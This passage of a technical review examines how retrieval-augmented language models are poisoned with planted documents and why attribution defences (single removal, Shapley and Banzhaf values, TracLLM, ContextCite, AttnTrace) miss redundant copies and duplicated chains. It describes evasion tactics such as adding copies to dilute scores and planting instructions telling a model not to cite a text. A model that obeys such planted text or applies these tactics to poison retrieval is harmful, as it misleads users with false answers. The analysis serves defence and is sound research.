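Yuan and colleagues point out that covering one region tests whether that region is necessary, while covering every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used. Identifying that copy would be of limited help to a defender, because deleting it would leave others that could have the same effect.

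This measurement has the same problem in other settings. Chen, Hou and colleagues found in *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) that it gives duplicated sentences scores near zero. They instead use Shapley values, which average a sentence's effect over many subsets of the sentences. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the measurement fails for the same reason in teams of AI agents when each agent has a clone that can do its work.

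A low score is therefore weak evidence that a document had no influence. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measure influence by removing one piece of information and having the model answer four more times. They call the piece non-influential if at least three of the new answers still match it. They caution that this label means only that they measured no change in the answer, and that the model may still have relied on the information. Their tests with several pieces used conflicting information. If three pieces had agreed, each could have counted as non-influential even if the answer depended entirely on the three together.

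Faster versions of the test do not help, because they approximate the same scores, which would still be near zero for redundant documents. Liu and colleagues compute these approximations more than 300 times faster, partly by using a smaller model. One of their shortcuts could even hide a group, because it estimates the effect of removing a whole paragraph by adding up the effects of removing each sentence alone. The estimated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA examples, but if two sentences state the same decisive fact, each can score zero even though removing both changes the answer.

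### Repeating the removal

Kumar and colleagues propose an iterative version of ZKIP because they reason that removing one poisoned document exposes the influence of the others. After removing the highest-scoring document, this version tests the remaining documents again and removes another if its score exceeds a stricter threshold. It stops after removing a set number of documents.

For example, a set of five documents might contain three poisoned ones, p1, p2 and p3, each enough to produce the target answer, and two honest ones, h1 and h2. In the first round, the model gives the target answer whichever document is missing, so all five scores are near zero. If the procedure only removes documents whose scores exceed a threshold, it stops without removing any.

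If the system always removes the top scorer, small differences in wording decide which document goes. Suppose it removes p1. In the second round, either p2 or p3 is still enough, so the scores remain near zero. The last poisoned document stands out in the third round only if the second document removed was also poisoned. If the first two choices are effectively random, the chance that both are poisoned is 3/5 × 2/4, or 30%. Otherwise, after three removals, at least one poisoned document remains and at least one honest document is gone. Removing one poisoned document exposes the others only when a single one remains, contrary to the reasoning behind the method.

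Removing three documents from a set of five, one at a time, can take 13 runs of the model. The first round takes six runs, one with all five documents as a reference and five with one document missing. The second round takes four runs and the third takes three. These later rounds need no new reference run, because the model has already answered without the removed documents. The runs cover 13 of the 32 possible subsets of the five documents, and the early removals determine which ones. In the example, they include the subset with only h1 and h2 if and only if the first two documents removed were both poisoned.

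The duplicated chain is easier to break this way, provided the procedure removes a document in the first round. If it removes a1, then a2 becomes the only document that connects Voss to the bridge. Removing a2 now changes the answer, so a2 gets a high score in the second round. Removing any of the other three planted documents first would work equally well.

It is then hard to know when to stop. Once the procedure has removed the poisoned documents a1 and a2, the system correctly answers "Norway" based on c alone. If the procedure runs a third round, removing c changes the answer, so c gets the highest score and the procedure deletes the only evidence for the correct answer. A threshold would not prevent this, because c's score is high.

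Repeated removal works better when some poisoned documents support the target answer more strongly than others. Suppose the target answer has a probability of 0.95 with three poisoned documents, and removing the strongest lowers it to 0.60, while removing either of the others alone lowers it only to 0.90. The strongest document then stands out in the first round, and removing it may make the next one easier to find. However, a single answer may not change despite the drop in probability, so the defender has to estimate these probabilities from repeated answers or use the log-probability that Liu and colleagues measure.

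Repeating the procedure can also help when two attacks compete. If one document supports "Denmark" and another supports "Sweden", the model may follow the first until the procedure removes it, then switch to the second. The second document has little effect at first, but another round can expose it.

### Masking in statistics

Statisticians have long known this problem as masking, in which one outlier (a data point far from the rest) hides the effect of another. Suppose two faulty measurements lie close together and both pull a fitted line upwards. If an analyst deletes only one, the other still holds the line up, so each looks harmless when tested alone. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) cites discussions of masking from 1980 and 1986.

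A worked example in *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers*, from the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, shows how testing for one outlier at a time can stop too soon. The data are 54 numbers, mostly between 1 and 4, with three high values of 5.34, 5.42 and 6.01. The test divides the distance between the most extreme value and the mean by the standard deviation. Because the three high values inflate the standard deviation, the result for 6.01 is 3.118, just below the cut-off of 3.158. An analyst who continues only after finding an outlier would stop after this first test and report none.

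The generalised test repeatedly removes the most extreme value, up to a limit chosen in advance (here ten), before determining how many were outliers. The third result, 3.179, exceeds its cut-off of 3.143, so the test finds three outliers. NIST also warns of the opposite error, called swamping, in which testing for too many outliers leads to an ordinary point being labelled an outlier. Deleting c after breaking the duplicated chain is a similar mistake.

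Still, removing points one at a time can work well in statistics. Huang and colleagues compared ways of checking whether dropping a very small part of a dataset could reverse the conclusion of a linear regression. An earlier study had found that leaving out 15 of more than 16,500 households could reverse the result of an influential microcredit trial. Repeatedly removing the most influential point and refitting the model was the only method that passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests. Several methods that added up the effects of single deletions failed.

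That method doesn't always find the most influential group. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five data points, where the aim is to find the three whose removal changes the slope most. The point with the largest effect by itself isn't one of them. A procedure that removes one point at a time removes that point first and cannot put it back, so it never finds the right three.

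Regression also has two advantages over document filtering. Deleting a data point usually shifts the estimate measurably, so an analyst can nearly always rank the points, whereas deleting any one of several redundant documents can leave the answer unchanged. An analyst who deletes 15 households by mistake also still has more than 16,000 left, while a filter that deletes three of five documents may have removed all the honest evidence. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) takes a different approach to masking, deleting randomly chosen groups of points instead of single ones.

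### When the filter removes an honest document

The test misses redundant poison but readily flags an honest document that is the only source of a fact. It can therefore make a true fact in one document look more suspicious than a false one repeated in three. Yuan and colleagues found that hiding a fact that appeared only once changed 67% to 89% of correct answers, depending on the model. When the fact appeared more than once, hiding one copy left most correct answers unchanged.

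Kumar and colleagues report such false positives and blame them for the loss of correct documents in their tests. At the 30% poisoning level with the specially trained retriever, adding ZKIP reduced the share of questions with the correct document in the final set from 31.8% to 27.4%, a net loss on 44 of the 1,000 questions. The filter stopped 13 attacks that had succeeded without it. Losing the correct document does not always make the answer wrong, since the model may still answer correctly from its training. With the ordinary retriever, the filter caused no net loss at either poisoning level.

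Another experiment suggests that better scoring would not easily fix this. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise poisoned documents from features such as their rank and the effect of removing them. The better classifier caught 79% of poisoned documents but also flagged 42% of honest ones, even though some of its features relied on knowing the correct answer.

The scores are unreliable for other kinds of questions too. If the true and false answers differ only in the year, their embeddings may be so similar that a successful attack barely affects the score. If the model is guessing, its answer may change no matter which document is left out, in which case the filter removes documents almost at random.

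The most damaging error turns a failed attack into a successful one. Suppose the system retrieves all five Halden Bridge documents but this time relies on c and correctly answers "Norway". Without c, it answers "Denmark". Removing any one planted document doesn't change the answer, so c gets the highest score. The entropy term may raise that score further, because without c the remaining documents no longer contradict each other and the model may become more certain. ZKIP then removes c, and the user receives the attacker's answer. An evaluation that counts only the attacks a filter stops would miss this error, so the multi-document test should also count questions that the system answers correctly without the filter but incorrectly with it.

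## Measuring the influence of a group

The single-removal test is a version of lawyers' but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, trace the idea to David Hume in the eighteenth century and credit the philosopher David Lewis with formalizing it in 1973. Lewis counted A as a cause of B if a chain of events links them and each event in the chain depends on the one before it.

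The but-for test fails under overdetermination, when several causes are each enough to produce the effect. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing one leaves the other to start the fire, so neither passes the test. None of the Halden Bridge documents passes it either, so by this test no document caused the answer "Denmark". Lewis's chains don't help, because a defender who can only add and remove documents doesn't observe any events between the documents and the answer.

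### Causes that contain several documents

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but apply it in hypothetical circumstances, which they call contingencies. The answer does not depend on a1 as things stand, but it would if a2 were missing, so a1 counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, a2, b1 and b2 are causes, but c is not, since no combination of the other documents makes the answer "Denmark" depend on c.

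Some contingencies lead to wrong verdicts. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the example of a prisoner who dies if A loads a gun and B fires it, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B does not fire, and C shoots. An early version of the definition made A's loading a cause of the death, because the death would depend on it if B had fired and C had not. A retrieved set can have the same structure. If the system retrieved a1, no b document and a planted page containing the whole false story, a1 should not count as a cause, because nothing would complete the step it supplies.

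Halpern's revised definition rules out such contingencies. A defender may hold other facts as they actually were but may not change them. Applied to documents, a group G is a cause of the target answer under three conditions:

1. The documents in G were in the retrieved set, and the model gave the target answer.
2. Without G, and perhaps with some other facts held as they actually were, the model would have given a different answer.
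3. No smaller part of G meets the first two conditions.

The causes of "Denmark" are then {a1, a2} and {b1, b2}, and a single document such as a1 is only part of a cause. These two sets are also the minimal removal sets. Causes and minimal removal sets coincide because removing one document from the input leaves the others in place, so holding the others fixed has no further effect.

The number of documents in a cause depends on how the documents support each other. In Halpern's forest, the lightning and the match are each a cause if the fire needs both, but only the pair is a cause if either is enough. Likewise, the simple chain {a1, b1} has two causes of one document each, while three redundant documents together form a single cause. The earlier definitions are still useful for listing every document that took part, but the revised one identifies which documents a defender has to remove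 together. *Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) applied the revised definition to networks of arguments that attack and defend each other. There too, changing one argument at a time missed overdetermined causes that changing several at once found.

These verdicts depend on what the defender records. Halpern adds variables to the forest-fire model for whether the lightning, the match or both started the fire, or for how intense it was. The lightning and the match then each count as a cause, because each is part of how this particular fire came about. A defender who records only whether the language model answers "Denmark" is using the simple causal model, in which the pair of documents is the cause. One who also records the answer's probability may find that removing a single document changes it.

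### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(n + 1), where n is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given winning vote decided the result, so each winning voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1.

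For a1, one other document, a2, must be removed first, so a1's responsibility is 1/2. The other three planted documents also have responsibility 1/2, and c has 0. In general, if adding documents never weakens the attack, a document's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal removal set that contains it.

This makes the score good at finding weak points. If an attacker plants a1 and five versions of b1, then a1 has a responsibility of 1 and each version of b1 has a responsibility of 1/5.

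However, responsibility requires a yes-or-no outcome. When v(S) takes values such as 0.6 or 0.9, the score depends on the defender's cut-off. The score also doesn't reflect how many combinations a document affects the answer in. Each of two redundant documents has a responsibility of 1/2, the same as a1, even though either one can produce the answer alone and a1 needs another document.

### Shapley and Banzhaf values

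Two measures from game theory account for every combination of documents. They treat the documents as players in a team and v(S) as what the players in S achieve together. The contribution of document d to a set S is v(S ∪ {d}) − v(S), the change in the probability of the target answer when d is added to S.

The Shapley value is a document's average contribution when the documents join one at a time in random order:

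φ(d) = Σ [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S ∪ {d}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all subsets S of the retrieved set that do not contain d. The factor with the factorials is the probability that the documents in S, and no others, come before d. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight instead:

β(d) = [1 / 2^(k − 1)] × Σ [v(S ∪ {d}) − v(S)]

If three redundant documents are added in random order, the first produces the target answer and the other two add nothing. Each document is first a third of the time, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The Banzhaf value averages a document's effect over the four subsets of the other two. The document changes the answer only when it joins the empty subset, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4.

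When the two documents in a chain are added in random order, the second completes the chain, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Each also has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, because adding it changes the outcome if its partner is already present but not if the set is empty.

In the duplicated chain, adding a1 changes the answer only when a2 is absent and at least one b document is present. This is true for three of the eight subsets of the other planted documents: {b1}, {b2} and {b1, b2}. The Banzhaf value of a1 is therefore 3/8. In a random order of the four planted documents, each of these three sets has a 1/12 probability of being exactly the set that precedes a1, so a1's Shapley value is 3/12, or 1/4. Including c doesn't change these values, and c gets 0.

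| Planted documents | Minimal removal sets | Responsibility of each | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three redundant documents | One set of three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Chain of two | Two sets of one | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Duplicated chain | {a1, a2} and {b1, b2} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

All three measures distinguish the planted documents in the duplicated chain from c, which neither the single-removal test nor the single-document test could do.

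*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) sets out four conditions for search engines that credit their sources, and the Shapley value is the only scoring rule that satisfies them all. Interchangeable documents get equal scores, documents that never change the value get zero, the scores add up to the total effect, and the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores. The total effect is v(R) − v(∅). If the model gives the target answer 95% of the time with the retrieved documents and 5% of the time from memory, the Shapley values add up to 0.90. Banzhaf values have no fixed total, and in the three examples they add up to 3/4, 1 and 3/2.

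Neither measure requires every document to help the attack. Suppose a false document d produces the target answer every time by itself but only 60% of the time alongside an honest document h, and the model never gives that answer otherwise. Then d has a Shapley value of 0.8 and h has a value of −0.2. The value for h is negative because h makes the attack less likely to succeed, so a defender should keep it.

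### How copies dilute the scores

Even Shapley and Banzhaf values can miss a group if the defender compares each document's score with a fixed threshold. An attacker can lower every planted document's score by adding copies, which also make the attack harder to stop. Each of m redundant documents has a Shapley value of 1/m and a Banzhaf value of 1/2^(m − 1), or 1/5 and 1/16 when there are five. A Shapley threshold of 0.3 would flag every document in a redundant group of three but none in a group of four. It would also flag both documents in a simple chain, at 1/2 each, but none in the duplicated chain, at 1/4 each.

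The size of the retrieved set limits this dilution. Since the Shapley values of the k retrieved documents add up to v(R) − v(∅), at least one document must have at least 1/k of that total. A threshold at that level always flags at least one document, though it may miss most of the group.

Copying one step also shifts credit to the other steps. With a1 and five versions of b1 in a random ordering, a1 completes the chain unless it comes before all five b documents, which happens one time in six. Its Shapley value is therefore 5/6, and each b document has 1/30. Together, the b documents account for 1/6 of the effect, compared with 1/2 when there was only one. A filter that removed only a1 would leave all five b documents in the corpus, and the attacker could restore the chain by planting one new version of a1.

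The Shapley values of redundant documents sum to 1 however many copies there are, so a defender should add up scores across a group of documents.

Another option is to treat the group as one player, with its documents either all present or all absent. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) defines such a score for sets of arguments, such as all those from one participant. When the five b documents are merged into one player, that player and a1 each get 1/2, so merging removes the shift in credit that remains when the documents' individual scores are summed.

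To merge documents, a defender has to know which ones belong together. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) groups documents with similar embeddings, computes a Shapley value for each group and divides it equally among the members. This suits the paper's purpose of paying the people whose product reviews go into a summary, but it is riskier against an attacker. Documents a1 and c both name a designer of the Halden Bridge, so their embeddings may be similar enough to group a false document with the honest one that contradicts it. Deliberately varied copies, like those in *Divide and Doubt*, may not cluster at all.

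A group's summed score does not show what happens when a defender removes the whole group, either. The Shapley values of a1 and a2 add up to 1/2, and so do those of a1 and b1, but of these two pairs only {a1, a2} is a minimal removal set. The joint removal effect, v(R) − v(R∖G), distinguishes them, since it is 1 for {a1, a2} and 0 for {a1, b1}. Naudot and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which two arguments each weaken a conclusion when assessed separately but strengthen it as a pair. Scores for single documents can help a defender choose which groups to test, but the defender still has to measure the effect of removing each group.

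### Experiments with redundant sources

Chen and colleagues, who use Shapley values to shorten a model's input, tested both approaches on a constructed example. The question was what the current standard dose of a painkiller was and who had issued it. Two of the ten sentences gave the new dose, two named the issuer, one gave the old dose, one said the old dose no longer applied, and four were irrelevant.

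| Sentences | Single-removal score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Two giving the new dose | 0 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.8 |
| Two naming the issuer | 0 and −0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| One withdrawing the old dose | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| One giving the old dose | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Four irrelevant ones | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 |

The four sentences that contain the answer can't be distinguished from the irrelevant ones by their single-removal scores. The methods give nearly the same scores to the sentences that have no duplicate. This is only one example, and the scores come from a small network trained to estimate how useful a set of sentences is, not from a language model's answers.

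The choice of method made almost no difference on ordinary test questions. Chen and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a relevant sentence above an irrelevant one. On HotpotQA, the rate was 78.4% with Shapley values and 77.9% with single removals, and on MS MARCO it was 77.3% with both. In a test that hid five relevant sentences in a long text, single removals had an average recall of 0.685. Shapley values estimated from 50 random orders had a recall of 0.655, and they did slightly better than single removals only with 500 or more orders. Good results for single removal on ordinary questions are therefore poor evidence that it would work against an attacker who plants copies.

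*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a similar comparison for AI agents that answer medical questions together. It scored the agents by removing them one at a time, then measured the correlation between the resulting ranking and the one from exact Shapley values (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). The correlation was 0 when every agent had a clone, as expected from the redundancy. With four different agents it was 0.443, which is more informative because it shows that single removal can misjudge contributions even when no agent has a copy.

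The same experiments indicate how noisy v(S) can be. A language model graded the agents' answers on 206 criteria, three times each, with settings meant to make its output repeatable. The three verdicts still disagreed on 5.3% of the criteria when all the agents took part, and on 22.3% for at least one subset of the agents. A defender who runs each subset only once may mistake this noise for influence.

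The retriever's relevance scores are an inaccurate substitute for these measurements. Ye and Yoganarasimhan compared such shortcuts with exact Shapley values for summaries of eight product reviews, using 24 products and two queries for each. The average error was more than 30% when credit was divided in proportion to relevance and more than 150% when it was divided equally. A relevance score depends only on how well a document matches the query, so each copy of a document gets credit as if it added something new.

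### Substitutes and complements

Scores for single documents do not show whether two documents replace each other or need each other. Their interaction does. For documents d and e, added to a set S that contains neither, it is

I(d, e; S) = v(S ∪ {d, e}) − v(S ∪ {d}) − v(S ∪ {e}) + v(S)

This is the effect of adding both documents minus the sum of their separate effects. It is negative when the documents are substitutes and positive when they are complements. With an empty S, two redundant documents give 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and a two-document chain gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1.

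The interaction between two documents depends on which other documents are present. In the duplicated chain, a1 and a2 are substitutes only if the set S of other documents includes a b document. Without one, neither has any effect, and their interaction is 0. Documents a1 and b1 are complements when S is empty, but their interaction is 0 if S contains a2 or b2. Averaged over all subsets of the other two planted documents, the interaction is −3/4 for a1 and a2 and +1/4 for a1 and b1.

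The interaction between two weak hints can change sign depending on how many other hints are present. Suppose any three of four hints are enough to produce the target answer. If one of the other hints is present, the two are complements, because both are needed to reach three. If both of the other hints are present, the same two are substitutes, because either one is enough.

A defender usually starts from the full retrieved set and removes documents, which reveals only the substitutes in the duplicated chain. When all other documents are present, the interaction is −1 for a1 and a2 and for b1 and b2, and 0 for every other pair. Removing documents in pairs therefore finds both minimal removal sets, but it does not show that the a and b documents form a chain. To detect the chain, the defender has to test small sets of documents on their own.

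Pairs are not always enough to describe a group. *Semantic Cooperative Games* uses an expansion that assigns a coefficient to every set of players, so that v(S) is the sum of the coefficients of all the sets contained in S. For the duplicated chain, the four pairs with one a and one b document each have a coefficient of +1, the four triples each have −1, and the full group of four has +1. The triples have negative coefficients because each contains two complete pairs, which would otherwise count the same answer twice.

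Dividing each coefficient equally among the members of its set gives the Shapley values. Document a1 belongs to two of the pairs, three of the triples and the full group, so its value is 2 × 1/2 − 3 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/4, the same as before. The Shapley value combines joint support and duplication in one number, so it can't show by itself how a group works.

### The number of runs

Computing exact Shapley values, Banzhaf values and interactions generally requires v(S) for every subset of the retrieved set. The number of subsets doubles with each added document, from 32 for five documents to 1,024 for ten. With five runs per subset to reduce noise, ten documents would take 5,120 runs for one question. This is feasible for investigating a reported error but not for checking every answer before a user sees it.

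Searching only for small removal sets takes fewer runs. With five documents, testing every single removal and every pair takes 15 runs beyond the original answer and finds both causes in the Halden Bridge example. With ten documents, testing every removal of up to three takes 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 runs. That search would still miss four redundant documents, and testing removals of four would take another 210 runs.

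Better algorithms can reduce the computation but cannot always avoid it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that lists every cause under Halpern's revised definition. It was practical for models of up to 15 variables, but the computation still grows exponentially in the worst case. The procedure works backwards through equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. A language model has no such equations for its documents, so a defender can learn how the output depends on them only by running the model.

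Patel and colleagues avoid repeated runs by changing what they measure. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. To value a set of sources, the method takes the set's best rating for each point, weights it by the point's importance, and adds up the results. Calculating exact Shapley values then requires only sorting and addition, and sources that support a point equally well share its credit equally. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, the method's overlap with human relevance labels was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. It used 5.4% of the tokens needed for the full calculation.

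For a defender, the drawback is that the ratings measure how well a document supports the answer, not whether the model would answer differently without it. Because the value adds up over key points, a document that supports one step of a two-step chain gets credit even when the other step is missing. A defender can use these scores to choose candidates, then confirm them by removing the documents and running the model again. Search methods that sample only some subsets also need this confirmation.

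### Influence and falsehood

Every measure based on v compares only the model's inputs and outputs, so none shows which documents the model used. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Halpern can identify Suzy's throw as the cause only by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, if a model produced "Denmark" using a1 and b1 but not a2 and b2, the Shapley values would still be 1/4 each.

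Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, raise a related objection to SHAP, a widely used tool for explaining predictions that builds on Shapley values. In their example, a bank checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected without a credit check, but SHAP tends to attribute the rejection about equally to her gender and her credit. This limitation matters more for identifying which document misled a particular user than for removing poisoned documents, because the unused copies have to be removed too.

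Influence also doesn't indicate that a document is false. In a Halden Bridge corpus with no attack, two honest documents might name the true designer and two others give Norway as the designer's birthplace. If the model answers "Norway" whenever it has at least one document of each kind, v for that answer has the same structure as v for "Denmark". Each document has a responsibility of 1/2, a Shapley value of 1/4 and a Banzhaf value of 3/8, and the interactions are the same too. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definition, so an honest biography that supplies a link in a false chain also gets the same score as a planted one.

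If a defender already knows that an answer is wrong, these measures can therefore identify the documents behind it. Otherwise, a high group score shows only that the answer depends on those documents. To tell planted documents from legitimate documents that agree, the defender needs evidence from outside v, such as where the documents came from.

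## Tracing a false answer to the group behind it and removing the group

Tracing starts from an answer that someone already knows is false. A user may have reported it, or the operator may have caught it in testing or with a fact-checking program. The defender therefore knows the target answer and can measure v(S) for it directly. The defender also has more time, since tracing one answer can take minutes, while a filter has to finish before the user sees a reply.

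Testing every subset is impractical because some systems show the model dozens of documents at once, and 50 documents have more than a quadrillion subsets. Tracing methods therefore use shortcuts to find the documents behind the false answer. The defender then has to remove those documents from the corpus, along with any spare poisoned documents that the retriever has not yet returned.

### Searching by halves

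Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, score groups of texts instead of single texts and discard the groups that seem irrelevant. The defender first chooses K, the number of texts that the search should return. The search then works as follows:

1. Divide the texts into two groups, and keep halving the groups until there are more than K of them.
2. Score each group by how much it raises the probability of the false answer.
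3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and drop the others from the input.
4. Split each remaining group in two and return to step 2. Stop when the K groups contain one text each.

With 200 texts and K = 5, the first stage produces eight groups of 25, and the search takes up to six rounds:

| Round | Groups scored | Texts in each group | Texts left after keeping five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
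| 1 | 8 | 25 | 125 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 or 13 | 60 to 65 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 or 7 | 30 to 35 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 or 4 | 15 to 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 or 2 | 5 to 10 |
| 6 | up to 10 | 1 | 5 |

The scores in step 2 can come from any attribution method. TracLLM mainly uses the Shapley value, which it estimates by adding the groups to the input in random orders. With 20 random orders per round, the whole search needs at most about 1,160 measurements of the answer's probability, compared with about 4,000 for estimating Shapley values for all 200 texts separately with 20 orders. Measurements in the later rounds also take less compute because the inputs are short. If the model's operator does not reveal probabilities, the defender can instead measure how closely each new answer's wording matches the false one.

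Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every planted text under either redundant or chained support. The proof assumes exact Shapley values, an answer that is either present or absent, and a K at least as large as the planted group.

The proof does not cover duplicated chains, and the search can miss half the texts in one. In the Halden Bridge example, suppose that a2, b1 and b2 land in one group and a1 in another. The group of three produces "Denmark" on its own, so adding the group with a1 never changes the answer. The group with a1 therefore scores 0, just like a group of irrelevant texts, and the search may drop it. A later split may separate b2 from a2 and b1. In that case b2 adds nothing, and the search may drop it too. If the search drops both a1 and b2, the defender deletes only a2 and b1, and the system still answers "Denmark" from the two texts that remain.

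Repeating the search would catch the leftover pair. Wang and colleagues propose this for attacks with more than K planted texts. After each search, the defender removes the texts found and searches again if the model still gives the false answer. They tested this with K = 5 on long documents containing ten copies of a planted instruction. The search stopped after 2.11 runs on average, and the attack success rate fell from 79% to 1%.

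### Why TracLLM averages only the largest contributions

An ordinary Shapley value averages over many orders in which a text could not affect the answer, such as when a1 joins before any b document. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest 20% of a text's contributions.

Averaging only the largest fifth of a document's marginal contributions counteracts the dilution that copies cause. In the duplicated chain, a1 completes the chain in a quarter of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/4, but the average of its largest fifth is 1. The score of each of five redundant documents likewise rises from 1/5 to 1, and with ten redundant documents it rises from 1/10 to 1/2. An attacker can still lower the scores by adding copies, but needs many more of them.

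The drawback is that a real model's probabilities fluctuate, so picking the largest contributions also picks some that are large only by chance, which raises the scores of honest texts. In tests on Natural Questions with five planted documents per question, the change still raised both precision and recall from 0.78 to 0.90 for the version of TracLLM that uses only Shapley values. Precision is the share of reported texts that are planted, and recall is the share of planted texts that are reported. The improvement was slight on a set of multi-hop questions.

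TracLLM also runs the search with single-removal scores and with single-document scores, then gives each text its highest score from any method. Taking the maximum preserves the high score of a text that only one method detects, whereas averaging would dilute it with the other two methods' low scores. However, the maximum also preserves a mistaken high score from any method.

### How much of the planted text the search finds

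The main test used the PoisonedRAG attack with five planted documents per question. The system retrieved 50 texts, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, and each method flagged five texts as suspect. The table shows recall, the share of the planted documents that each method found. One of the methods is ContextCite, which fits a simple formula to the effects of removing texts at random.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds per answer on Natural Questions |
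|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 24% | 27% | 34% | 32.5 |
| Single document | 87% | 77% | 76% | 1.8 |
| Shapley values from 10 random orders | 82% | 75% | 72% | 152.2 |
| ContextCite | 83% | 74% | 75% | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 89% | 80% | 79% | 144.2 |

Removing one document at a time performed far worse than the other methods, as expected with redundant documents. Guessing five of the 50 texts at random would find about 10% of the planted ones. The single-document test, which suits PoisonedRAG's redundant documents, came within two or three percentage points of TracLLM on each question set and took about an eightieth of the time on Natural Questions.

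TracLLM's lead over the single-document test was larger when there were fewer copies. Averaged over the three question sets, the single-document test found 78% of the planted texts when there was one per question, and 80% when there were three or five. TracLLM found 92% with one, 88% with three and 83% with five, as each extra copy made the others a little harder for it to find, even with the adjusted averaging.

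The extra running time helps mainly against chains. Wang and colleagues planted two texts that worked only together. One attributed the true answer and a false answer to different publications, and the other contained an instruction about which publication to follow. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, the single-document test found 36% of these texts and TracLLM found 91%.

They came close to testing a duplicated chain as well. In one experiment, they split a planted instruction across two neighbouring passages and inserted the pair one, three or five times. But they averaged the results with those for unsplit instructions, so it is unclear how well the search handled the split ones.

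TracLLM always returns K texts, so some of them may be legitimate. When only one text was planted per question, at least four of the five returned texts had to be legitimate, and precision was 18%. A defender should therefore check which removals stop the false answer before deleting anything permanently.

Removing all five suspects stopped most attacks. With three planted documents per question, the attack success rate fell from 50% to 7% on Natural Questions, from 68% to 19% on HotpotQA and from 39% to 16% on MS MARCO. Without any attack, the systems gave the target answer on 5%, 17% and 9% of the questions, respectively, so the rate after removal was noticeably higher than the no-attack rate only on MS MARCO.

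A much simpler method is to ask a language model which texts support the false answer. GPT-4o found 88% of the planted texts on Natural Questions this way, almost as many as TracLLM. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to each planted text telling the model not to cite it, the figure fell to 50%. A method that measures the effect of texts on the answer is harder to manipulate with such instructions.

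### What a linear model misses

Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced ContextCite in 2024. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method removes random selections of texts, records the probability of the answer each time, and fits a linear formula to the results:

predicted v(S) = w₀ + the sum of the weights of the texts in S

A text's weight is its estimated contribution. The fitting procedure, Lasso, tends to set most weights to exactly zero, which suits a long input where few texts matter.

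A linear formula gives each text a fixed effect regardless of which others are present, so it cannot represent a chain or a set of substitutes. Fitting the formula by ordinary least squares to all subsets of the five Halden Bridge documents gives each planted document a weight of 3/8, gives c a weight of 0 and sets w₀ to −3/16. These weights equal the Banzhaf values and correctly separate the planted documents from the honest one. But the formula predicts the same probability, 9/16, whether a1 and a2 are removed or a1 and b1 are, although only removing a1 and a2 stops the answer. The weights can therefore help identify suspect documents but cannot show which of them to remove together.

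Redundant copies also make most random removals uninformative. If each text has an even chance of staying in the input, all five copies of a false claim are missing from only one sample in 32. ContextCite takes 64 samples by default, so only about two would show what happens without the planted documents. Wang and colleagues used 500 samples in their comparison, which would give about 16. With m copies, the share of informative samples is 1 in 2^m, so each additional copy doubles the number of samples needed.

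### Attention spread over several copies

Methods that remove texts have to run the model many times. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses attention weights, which the model computes as it reads. For each word the model processes, these weights determine how much each earlier token (a word or piece of a word) contributes to its internal representation of that word. A text with high attention weights from the words of a false answer is a likely source of that answer.

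The difficulty is that tokens compete for attention. If b_j is the model's relevance score for token j, the attention weight of that token is

exp(b_j) / Σ exp(b_i)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. The weights add up to 1. If m tokens from different planted documents have the same relevance score, none of them can have a weight above 1/m, so five copies limit each other to 1/5. The AttnTrace paper proves a more general limit, which becomes looser as the tokens' internal representations become less alike. It also reports an experiment on HotpotQA that replaced clean texts with planted ones while keeping the input the same length. The highest weight on any planted token fell steadily as the number of planted texts rose.

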